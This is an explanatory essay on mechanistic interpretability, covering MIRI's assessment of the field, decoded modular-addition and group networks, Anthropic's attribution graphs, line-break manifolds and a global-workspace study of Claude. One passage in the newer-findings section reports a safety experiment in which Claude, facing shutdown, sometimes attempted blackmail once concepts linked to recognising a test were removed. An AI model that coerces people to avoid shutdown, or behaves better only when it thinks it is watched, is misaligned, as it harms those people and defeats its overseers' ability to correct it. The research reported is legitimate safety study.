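On the *If Anyone Builds It* page about what experts understand, Yudkowsky says he started applauding hard as soon as the demonstration ended. He had never seen anyone "directly debug an LLM thought", meaning find an influence inside the model's numbers and remove it to fix a problem. He allowed that somebody might have done it earlier, perhaps in private at an AI company. The explanation was also at a level he cares about, because it addressed what the model was treating 9.9 and 9.11 as, rather than arithmetic on weights, and why the model had done something surprising.

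He then said that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Soares similarly says that programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to something they wrote, say "whoops", and fix it, but that nobody can do that with a modern AI.

Yudkowsky's next reservation was that knowing "some related semantics" about millions of positions in a network is different from knowing everything about the meaning of even one. The scores that Choi and colleagues report support this, since a typical label leaves most of its neuron's activity unexplained. He also thought that humanity was no closer to understanding how language models talk to people like a person, which no AI could do for decades before. The demonstration did not explain that ability, since it covered only a mistake in a conversation.

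### The verdict and its figures

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that page partly in response to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told the US President and the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opaque reasoning. Interpretability researchers also rejected the claim, so MIRI is not alone in its pessimism about how much anyone understands. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false.

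They call themselves fans of interpretability and still support spending a billion dollars on it, but they are pessimistic about its progress. They call its researchers "the biochemists of AI", people who take apart an undocumented system that no human designed and ask whether anything in it can be understood. They think real biochemists are well ahead, even though AI researchers can read every number in a network and biochemists cannot read out the position of every atom.

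They guess that interpretability has come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to being able to deal with AI's big problems. This estimate measures progress towards solving problems, whereas their Deep Blue figure, also a guess by their own account, is a comparison with how well engineers knew that program.

The two ends of this range imply very different timelines. As an illustration, if useful understanding doubled every two years, the field would need about 11 years starting from 1/50th and about 25 years starting from 1/5,000th. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful than either figure implies, because each new generation of models tends to be much more complex than the last, and they find it hard to see interpretability catching up at its current pace.

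### A shortage of understanding, or the wrong kind?

If MIRI's verdict is that interpretability has produced too little understanding, the field should continue in the same direction and make much more progress. But if the verdict is that this is the wrong kind of understanding, the field could label every neuron perfectly and still lack what theory-first researchers want.

Much of the wording suggests that interpretability has produced too little understanding rather than the wrong kind. A fraction such as 1/50th makes sense only if the remaining progress is of the same kind as the progress already made. Yudkowsky also compares the Transluce result to climbing one more foot up a thousand-foot mountain. He and Soares partly blame the slow progress on the field's youth and lack of money, guessing that in early 2025 it had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making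 AI more capable. More people and money would be an odd remedy if the research were producing the wrong kind of knowledge.

Other passages are hard to read that way. Yudkowsky said that Transluce had brought humanity no closer to understanding how models converse. The page also treats why an AI is thinking something as a harder question than what it is thinking, and a later section is headed "The parts we understand are at the wrong level of abstraction".

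That heading looks like the best evidence for the second reading, but the text beneath it is less decisive. It lists physics, transistors, the AI's architecture, and the weights, activations and training method as examples of levels that are too low. It does not mention labels such as "Bible verses", which are at a higher level than raw activations. Somebody could accept the whole passage and still think Transluce was working at a useful level.

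*Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, another page of the supplement, offers stronger support. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares call reading a mind "a far cry" from understanding it in detail. They contrast today's models with hypothetical AIs designed carefully from a mature theory of intelligence. An alarm might help researchers find and fix a flaw in one of those designs, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that developers of today's models would just retrain the AI until the alarm stopped.

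Most plausibly, they are making both complaints, but about different things. The fractions and the mountain describe interpretability's real but tiny progress at reading what a model is thinking. They also want a theory of why such minds work, and they give no fraction for that. Better readings might help somebody find the theory, but would not add up to one on their own.

### Newer findings

The Transluce result was among the most impressive that Yudkowsky and Soares had seen by December 2024, and researchers have gone further since. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, described a way to translate activations into readable English. Two months later, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* described a small part of Claude's internal activity that holds concepts Claude could put into words.

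The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the second result and the reactions to it in *No Space Like J-Space*. When the researchers replaced France with China in this workspace, Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed together. In another experiment, Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive who was going to shut it down. Normally, it remarked that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed concepts such as "fake" and "simulation" from the workspace, it made such remarks in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180.

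Mowshowitz calls the work a major advance in understanding language models. Nanda was more careful, saying the workspace hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions but it is easy to read too much into explanations fitted after the results are in. Mowshowitz quotes neither Yudkowsky nor Soares, so here we can only infer their view of the work from what they wrote about Transluce.

By that standard, the blackmail experiment deserves at least as much praise. The researchers again found an internal influence on the model's behaviour and changed that behaviour by removing it, and this time the behaviour matters for safety. But the study does not resolve Yudkowsky's largest reservation. When the researchers removed the workspace altogether, Claude lost some of its ability to reason internally, yet it still wrote coherently and kept most of its other abilities. Much of what lets it hold a conversation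 must therefore lie elsewhere in the network.

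## Modular addition: a small network decoded almost completely

Nobody can explain most of what happens inside a conversational model, so some researchers study networks small enough to explain almost completely. The best-known example takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and outputs the remainder after division by 113. This is called modular addition, and people do it with 12 when they work out that four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

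Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task. The network has a single layer with 512 neurons and only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They studied its weights and activations and worked out that it turns both numbers into positions on a circle and adds them by rotation.

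### Adding by rotation

Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 at equal distances around a circle. To add 80 to 50, you start at 50 and move 80 places further round. A full turn is 113 places and brings you back to where you started, which takes care of the remainder. The network represents each number a by the coordinates of its point on such a circle:

cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

The whole number k is the frequency. If k is 1, consecutive numbers are one place apart on the circle, and if k is 30 they are 30 places apart. The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency.

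It then combines the two inputs using an identity from school trigonometry, along with a similar one for sines:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 50 and 80 with k = 1, this gives:

(−0.9354)(−0.2611) − (0.3536)(−0.9653) ≈ 0.2442 + 0.3413 = 0.5855

The right answer is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17, and 0.5855 is the cosine for 17. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the one with the highest:

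score of c = sum over k of αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here αₖ is how much frequency k counts. At c = 17, a + b − c is exactly 113, so every cosine is 1, the highest value it can have. At c = 18, a + b − c is 112, and the cosines fall short of 1 by an amount that depends on k:

for k = 1: 1 − cos(2π × 112/113) ≈ 0.0015

for k = 30: 1 − cos(2π × 30 × 112/113) ≈ 1.10

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 17, scores only slightly higher than 18, so a tiny inaccuracy could make the network output 18. With k = 30, 17 scores well above 18, but two other answers come just as close. Since 30 × 49 is one more than a multiple of 113, the answers 49 places either side of 17, which are 66 and 81, score only 0.0015 lower. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has two answers this close to the right one. Using several frequencies solves this, since an answer that nearly ties on one circle usually scores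 much lower on others.

| Frequencies, counted equally | Score of 17 | Closest rivals | How far they fall short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 16 and 18 | 0.0015 |
| 30 | 1 | 66 and 81 | 0.0015 |
| 1 and 30 | 2 | 13 and 21 | 0.10 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 5 | 1 and 33 | 2.41 |

The last row has the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network. That network weights them unequally, so its margins are somewhat different.

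### The ablation evidence

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Of the 56 distinct frequencies possible for 113 numbers, only six were prominent in the network's representation of its inputs, and five of those mattered later in the network. The score formula, with one fitted weight for each of the five, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each question.

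Nanda and colleagues then ran ablations, which remove part of a network or replace it with something simpler. They measured the effect by the loss, a penalty that is close to zero when a network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answers. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
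| Replace the scores with the fitted formula | 0.000000047 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.000000072 |
| Remove the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that carry the result from the neurons to the scores | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably. The most persuasive results are those where removing everything outside the explanation improved the network's performance. If a second, undiscovered mechanism had been helping, that removal should have done some harm.

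This explanation comes much closer than anything found in a large language model to the completeness of the Deep Blue engineers' understanding of their program, but it still has gaps. The wave formulas fit 433 neurons well, and the researchers left the other 79 untouched in that test. They also did not fully explain how neurons that only add up inputs and cut off negative totals can multiply one cosine by another. According to a later paper by Wu and others, a separate team showed that the neurons can be seen as jointly approximating an integral.

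The explanation is also at the right level, because it describes a procedure a person could carry out by hand. It does fairly well on discovered units too. The researchers chose to look for waves because the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into frequencies, is a standard tool, but the result depended on the network. A network organised differently could have spread its activity over all 56 frequencies, whereas this one concentrated it on a handful.

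### A prediction about training

The network's learning followed a pattern researchers call grokking. It quickly memorised the 30% of questions in its training data but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got nearly everything right. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could check how well earlier versions of the network did with those frequencies alone. They found that the rotation mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400, and that the sudden improvement came later, while the network lost what it had memorised.

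This explains a surprising event only in retrospect, because the check needs the frequencies of the finished network. The researchers acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would happen. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this theory to predict two new effects, which they then observed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that had learned the general rule goes back to memorising after further training on less data. These predictions count towards the generality test because they were made in advance, though they concern how such networks learn rather than which algorithm they end up with.

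### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in networks with more layers, other primes and other amounts of training data. But a fairly small change to the architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation algorithm the "clock". It has to multiply cosines, and they argued that the network's attention can do this. They trained another version, with modulus 59 instead of 113, and fixed its attention so that it could only add the two inputs.

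This version also reached perfect accuracy, apparently by taking the point halfway between its two inputs. On a clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can determine the sum from the line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza" algorithm because these lines divide the disc into slices.

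The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the exact centre of the clock face. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is there too, and from the centre there is no way to tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

pizza score of c = |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Here n is the number being divided by. With n = 113 and k = 1, the factor is about 0.67 for 50 + 80 but only 0.014 for 37 + 93, although both sums have the answer 17. The clock would give 17 the same score both times. The network with fixed attention clearly showed this weakness and compensated by using several circles. When the researchers left it with one circle, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly, compared with 91.4% with three.

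When Zhong and colleagues let the attention work more freely, networks switched quite sharply from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. The architecture therefore gives a reason to expect one algorithm or the other. But many of their networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34.31% arranged the numbers in circles by the team's strict measure, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated three-dimensional curve, and the team left most of these cases for later work.

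### One algorithm behind the variants?

If a small change in architecture produces a new algorithm, explaining one network does little to explain others. Several later papers argue that the differences between the algorithms are superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of one general strategy, which it compares to the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

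The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. This works because 91 is 7 × 13 and the two factors share no divisor other than 1. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but a network can do something similar with frequencies. For 50 + 80, frequency 1 narrows the answer to 17 and nearby numbers such as 16 and 18. Frequency 30 narrows it to 17 and numbers such as 66 and 81. Only 17 is a strong candidate on both lists. McCracken and colleagues call these lists "approximate cosets".

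They also proved a result about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that every neuron uses a single frequency, and that m frequencies are drawn at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other answer by more than δm, as long as:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a 90% probability and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. For n = 1,130 it is about 7.1, so eight are enough. The number needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. When the team trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on many values of n, the number of frequencies the networks learned closely followed a logarithmic curve. This is probably the best evidence of generality in this line of work, because a mathematical argument gave the number of frequencies to expect in networks of very different sizes.

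The explanation still has gaps. Simple one-layer networks that receive their inputs in raw form learn all the available frequencies. If researchers add another layer or let the network learn its own representation of the inputs, the number drops to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this drop but do not know why it happens. They had first expected networks to use the exact theorem, and loosened that hypothesis when many frequencies did not fit. This is a normal way to improve a hypothesis, but the looser version covers more networks partly because it is less specific about each one.

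Seven months later, some of the same researchers made a stronger claim. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the networks labelled clocks and pizzas use the same algorithm. The researchers downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong's team and looked at the numbers going into the neurons. In both, the pairs of inputs formed the same flat disc, the pattern expected of a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

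If they are right, the explanation of the middle step in the most thoroughly decoded network may need rewriting. The input circles and the final sum of cosines would remain, but the attention would not multiply in the way the original account suggests. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs, after negative totals are set to zero, while the later papers fit theirs to the neurons' inputs. Zhong and colleagues had mostly measured the outputs of whole networks, and two networks could share a first stage and still produce different patterns of scores. Whether two such networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed a description of an algorithm has to be.

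The circles themselves have held up better. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and contrasts its two dimensions with the 112 that a general theory of classifiers predicts for 113 possible answers. But the networks that Zhong's team found without circles remain a problem. The central theorem of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assumes that each neuron responds to one wave for each input, so it cannot cover a network organised differently.

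### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is one of the simplest examples of a group, a mathematical structure in which any two operations combine into another and every operation can be reversed. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as a single shuffle, and several teams trained networks to predict which one.

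Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, a table of numbers that acts like a rotation in several dimensions, and then multiply the matrices. Mathematicians call these matrices irreducible representations. The rotation algorithm for modular addition would be a special case that uses circles, the simplest representations. Chughtai et al. found the same general algorithm across groups and architectures, but the random numbers that training started from affected which representations a network learned and how many.

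Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated that setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron helps check one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the first card to fifth place. This happens if the first shuffle moves the card to some place and the second shuffle moves whatever is in that place to fifth. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places when it reads the first shuffle, and the same numbers with opposite signs when it reads the second. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards. The team tested this account with interventions and said they had completely reverse engineered the network.

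Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons. The neurons follow single representations, as Chughtai's team had said, and they also respond to the groups of shuffles that Stander's team had identified. Neither account precisely described how the neurons work together. Wu's team did, showing that the representation shuffles a small set of points among themselves, like the corners of a tetrahedron.

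Their account also explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another with the same number of dimensions, which had puzzled the first team. The more common one needs a set of only 5 points, and a circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of points, so it needs at least 25 neurons. The other needs 10 points and therefore at least 100 neurons. Among the other representations, too, networks more often learn the ones that need smaller sets. Theory-first researchers ask for this kind of explanation of why a structure appears, although this one was found after the pattern was already known.

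Even so, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained on shuffles of five cards. They tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing useful for most of the rest. Proofs based on the earlier coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, though a poor guarantee can also result from translating an explanation badly into a proof.

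*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) takes up the question for any finite group and may lead to a more general theory. A proof that training must produce spectral representations would bring researchers much closer to explaining a class of systems from general principles, if its assumptions hold for networks that people actually train. So far, McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that their strategy covers all groups. They have evidence from the two extremes, modular addition and shuffles, but have not examined the groups in between.

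### How safe is a convincing explanation?

These disputes arose under the best conditions interpretability researchers are likely to have. They already understood the mathematics well, could test every possible input, and could train as many copies of a network as they liked. Stander and colleagues warned that even here it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, and said it took a lot of effort to work out why their conclusions differed from the earlier team's.

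The most worrying result concerns interventions, the usual way to confirm an explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset study's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So an explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong about the network, if the tests would give similar results under a different explanation.

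A good numerical fit can mislead in the same way. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network that they believed was running the pizza algorithm, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula also accounted for about 75%. Someone who had only thought of the clock might have accepted 75% and put the rest down to noise, with no rival formula to show what was missing. The problem is worse for the neuron labels for Llama, which fit much less well.

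Explanations of small networks are still valuable despite these errors. Researchers found the errors within a few years using ordinary interpretability methods, and much of the original picture survived, including the circles and the final sum of cosines. Later work mostly revised claims about exactly how the neurons combine their inputs and claims that an explanation was complete. A careful reader in 2023 could have trusted the broad mechanism while doubting the word "fully". But known mathematics and an exhaustive list of inputs helped expose these errors, and nobody has either for a frontier model.

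### What a theory-first researcher might say

Nanda and colleagues thank both Wentworth and Hilton for discussion or feedback on their paper, so theory-first researchers have at least taken an interest in this work. We have to infer what they would conclude from it, based on their stated standards.

Wentworth has reason to like the result. Networks trained only on examples of sums arranged the numbers in a circle, as a mathematician would, which is the kind of match between network and environment he hopes to prove. The later findings about shuffles also support his view. But modular addition is pure mathematics with a very clean structure, so the result is weak evidence about what networks do with messier parts of the world.

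Soares would probably want more. To pass his test, researchers must hand-write programs that nobody could write before, and anyone can write modular addition in one line. Knowing how this network does modular addition doesn't help anyone write a program that holds a conversation. The network is also too simple to test his expectation that most complicated systems work for horribly complicated reasons.

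The robustness test barely applies so far, because researchers can check all 12,769 questions and nobody has trained a network to defeat the explanation. But a monitor that watched for frequency 14 would be useless if further training moved the network to different frequencies, and the frequencies already vary between training runs. The general strategy of combining several frequencies might be much harder to train away, but that would need testing.

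We can learn almost nothing about agency from this case. The network only outputs an answer to one addition problem at a time. It has no goal that it could pursue in more than one way, no model of a world that contains it, and no successor to trust, so even a perfect account of its arithmetic would not help answer Demski's questions about agency.

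## Attribution graphs: mechanisms traced in a large language model

Researchers could test the addition network on every possible input, but nobody can do that with a model that writes poems and answers questions in many languages. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that explain such a model one output at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

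### How to build an attribution graph

A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, whose neurons process the information at each word. Single neurons are poor units of description, so the researchers trained a substitute that imitates the MLP layers using many more features than there are neurons, with only a few active at once. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 on average were active on each word or piece of a word. The researchers call a model with the substitute in place a replacement model.

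A replacement model running on its own often gives different output from the original model. The best one for a smaller, 18-layer research model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. So the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study. They add error terms, which equal the difference between each real layer's output and its replacement's, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections force the output to match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way inside.

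With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Each earlier feature contributes its own activity multiplied by the strength of its connection. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives:

from a "Texas" feature: 4 × 0.5 = 2.0

from a "capital" feature: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2

from an error term: 0.8

total input = 4.0

Half of the input comes from "Texas", and a fifth comes from an error term that nobody can interpret. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the words of the prompt to the model's output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers remove the less influential ones. They then group similar features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. The simple diagrams in the papers show these groups.

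The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in Claude itself and see what changes. They label and group the features before seeing the results, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the outcome.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group then promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, so Claude apparently uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

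When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features instead, the Texas features stayed active and Claude no longer answered with a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

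This is the same kind of swap as in the Peru and Kenya example, except that the researchers knew from the graph which features to replace. It is strong evidence that Claude represents the state as a separate step, though it doesn't show how often Claude reasons like this.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two main paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "add something near 57" feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school.

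The interventions mostly supported the two-path explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which was still roughly the right size and ended in the digit you'd get from adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but Claude answered 91. The researchers report this mismatch and warn against reading too much into such numbers.

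They also have a general argument for the middle step. A simple feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one such feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Let a₁ be what the feature receives when the first number is 1, b₄ what it receives when the second number is 4, and so on:

1 + 4 gives a₁ + b₄

2 + 3 gives a₂ + b₃

1 + 3 gives a₁ + b₃

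2 + 4 gives a₂ + b₄

The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four quantities as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs add up to the same amount. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, such as features that recognise particular pairs of final digits. Few mechanisms in the two papers follow from a general reason like this one, which applies to any network made of such units.

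Claude also reuses the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" outside ordinary sums. The feature is active when Claude predicts the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as this explanation implies.

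Ameisen and colleagues compare their account with a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found evidence that language models add numbers with something like the clock algorithm from the modular addition networks. The two accounts broadly agree, but some of Claude's features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a wave-based description. So even for two-digit sums, researchers can break the computation into either of two partly overlapping sets of parts.

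### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes. The team calls them "existence proofs", meaning that they show a mechanism at work in a particular context but not how common it is. Even in these cases, the researchers say they found only a small fraction of what was going on. Anthropic's summary of the two papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

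Some of the missing activity is in the error terms. The normalised error of Haiku's substitute averaged 21.7% across layers, and it can be much larger on unusual text. In one test, a user asked Claude, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program to steal passwords. Claude refused, but almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

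A larger gap is that the graphs show what information moved from one word to another but not why, because the researchers copy the attention patterns. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, Claude picks option B, 1945, from a list of three. The graph attributes this choice to an active feature for "the text after B", but does not show how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

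The tests have limits too. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features, check only whether the effects go in the expected direction, and use whichever layer gives the strongest effect. More systematic checks gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when they made the same change to the corrected replacement model and the original, the differences between the two grew quickly from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues had already shown on small networks that interventions can appear to confirm a false explanation, so coarse tests on groups of features are unlikely to catch every mistake.

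Labels can also be wrong. The researchers at first thought a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a check that is impossible for features about refusal or deception.

### How a model knows when to break a line

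*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an attribution graph for a single prompt and goes on to explain a whole skill, predicting where a line of text will end. In many old documents, every line has the same maximum length. To predict a line's end, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to count the characters so far, work out the maximum from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. It receives text only as numbers and cannot see the page, but it still learns any limit from 15 to 150 characters by about the third line.

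The graph contained features for particular ranges of character count, such as 35 to 55. The team found ten of these, which overlap and together cover the whole line. They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation, so the ten features and the curve describe the same thing.

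A curve lets an attention head compare the count with the limit. As a simplified example, place both numbers on a circle, with 2 degrees for each character. The head turns the count forward by 10 degrees and then measures how well it lines up with the limit:

match = cos(2° × (count + 5 − limit))

The match peaks at 1 when five characters remain, whether the limit is 50 or 80. If the model stored the two numbers as magnitudes along a single direction, the head could only multiply them. The result would keep growing as the line filled up, without showing when the end was near.

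A circle is too imprecise, though, because the match falls by only 0.0006 when six characters remain instead of five. The addition network had the same problem with a single frequency and solved it by using several. Claude's curve bends through more dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart. Claude then combines several heads with different offsets, because one head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

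To decide whether to break the line, Claude compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents the two in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tested a line with 42 of its 50 characters filled, where the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more. They replaced the stored count with the average activations for other counts, and this changed whether Claude broke the line.

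Gurnee and colleagues also explain the curve's shape. A separate dimension for each of 150 counts would waste capacity, while a single line would need enormous numbers to keep neighbouring counts distinct. Packing an ordered series into a few dimensions makes the curve ripple, so each count's representation is similar to its neighbours', opposed to those a little further off, and slightly similar to some beyond those. A simulation of 100 points that attract their neighbours and repel the rest produces the same pattern without a language model. In three dimensions, the simulated curve looks like the seam of a baseball, and other researchers have found that shape in representations of colours, dates and years. Chris Olah, a co-author, predicted similar ripples before another researcher found them in a vision network.

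This result comes much closer to principled understanding than the Dallas graph does. The argument applies to any network that has to store an ordered quantity precisely in limited space, and it had some success predicting results in advance. But it does not predict which quantities a network will represent or how many dimensions it will use.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up on open-weight models and found features with similar hill-shaped responses to position. Larger models were not always better at breaking lines. Automatic labels often missed what the features were doing, which is another reason to distrust explanations that depend on labels alone.

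### A theory from neuroscience

In July 2026, Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full study behind the workspace finding that Mowshowitz called a major advance. It compares Claude with global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars originated and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed into an account of the brain. On this theory, many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and at any moment a little information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. This is the information people can report, hold in mind and reason about.

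The researchers looked for Claude's equivalent of reportable information. They measured how a small change to the activations in a middle layer affects the words Claude is likely to produce, either immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts because a pattern can lead to a word in one context without representing it in general. The result is a direction in the activations for each word in Claude's vocabulary that makes Claude more disposed to say that word. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and J-space is the researchers' name for the activity that those few account for.

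The researchers selected the patterns in the J-space only because Claude could put them into words, and then found, "rather surprisingly", that they have the other properties of a workspace. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the experiments. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. The character count from the line-break study is normally absent from the J-space but enters it when a task requires Claude to use the count explicitly.

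Global workspace theory did not predict this structure in Claude, but it came first and gave the researchers a starting point and a list of properties to test, so they did not simply pick a theory to suit their results. The theory describes brains, where the workspace depends on signals passing back and forth between regions. A language model has no such loops while it computes a single word, and *Verbalizable Representations* says it was not obvious that a model should have a workspace at all. The researchers matched the theory to Claude as they went along.

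Two later tests come closer to real predictions. If Claude reasons silently with the same patterns it uses for speech, training what it would say should also change how it thinks. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without being interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new patterns from the J-space.

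Dehaene and Naccache suggested the other test. In people, information enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, and they asked whether the J-space works the same way. In further analyses, ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous in the early layers, but the J-space soon settled on one interpretation.

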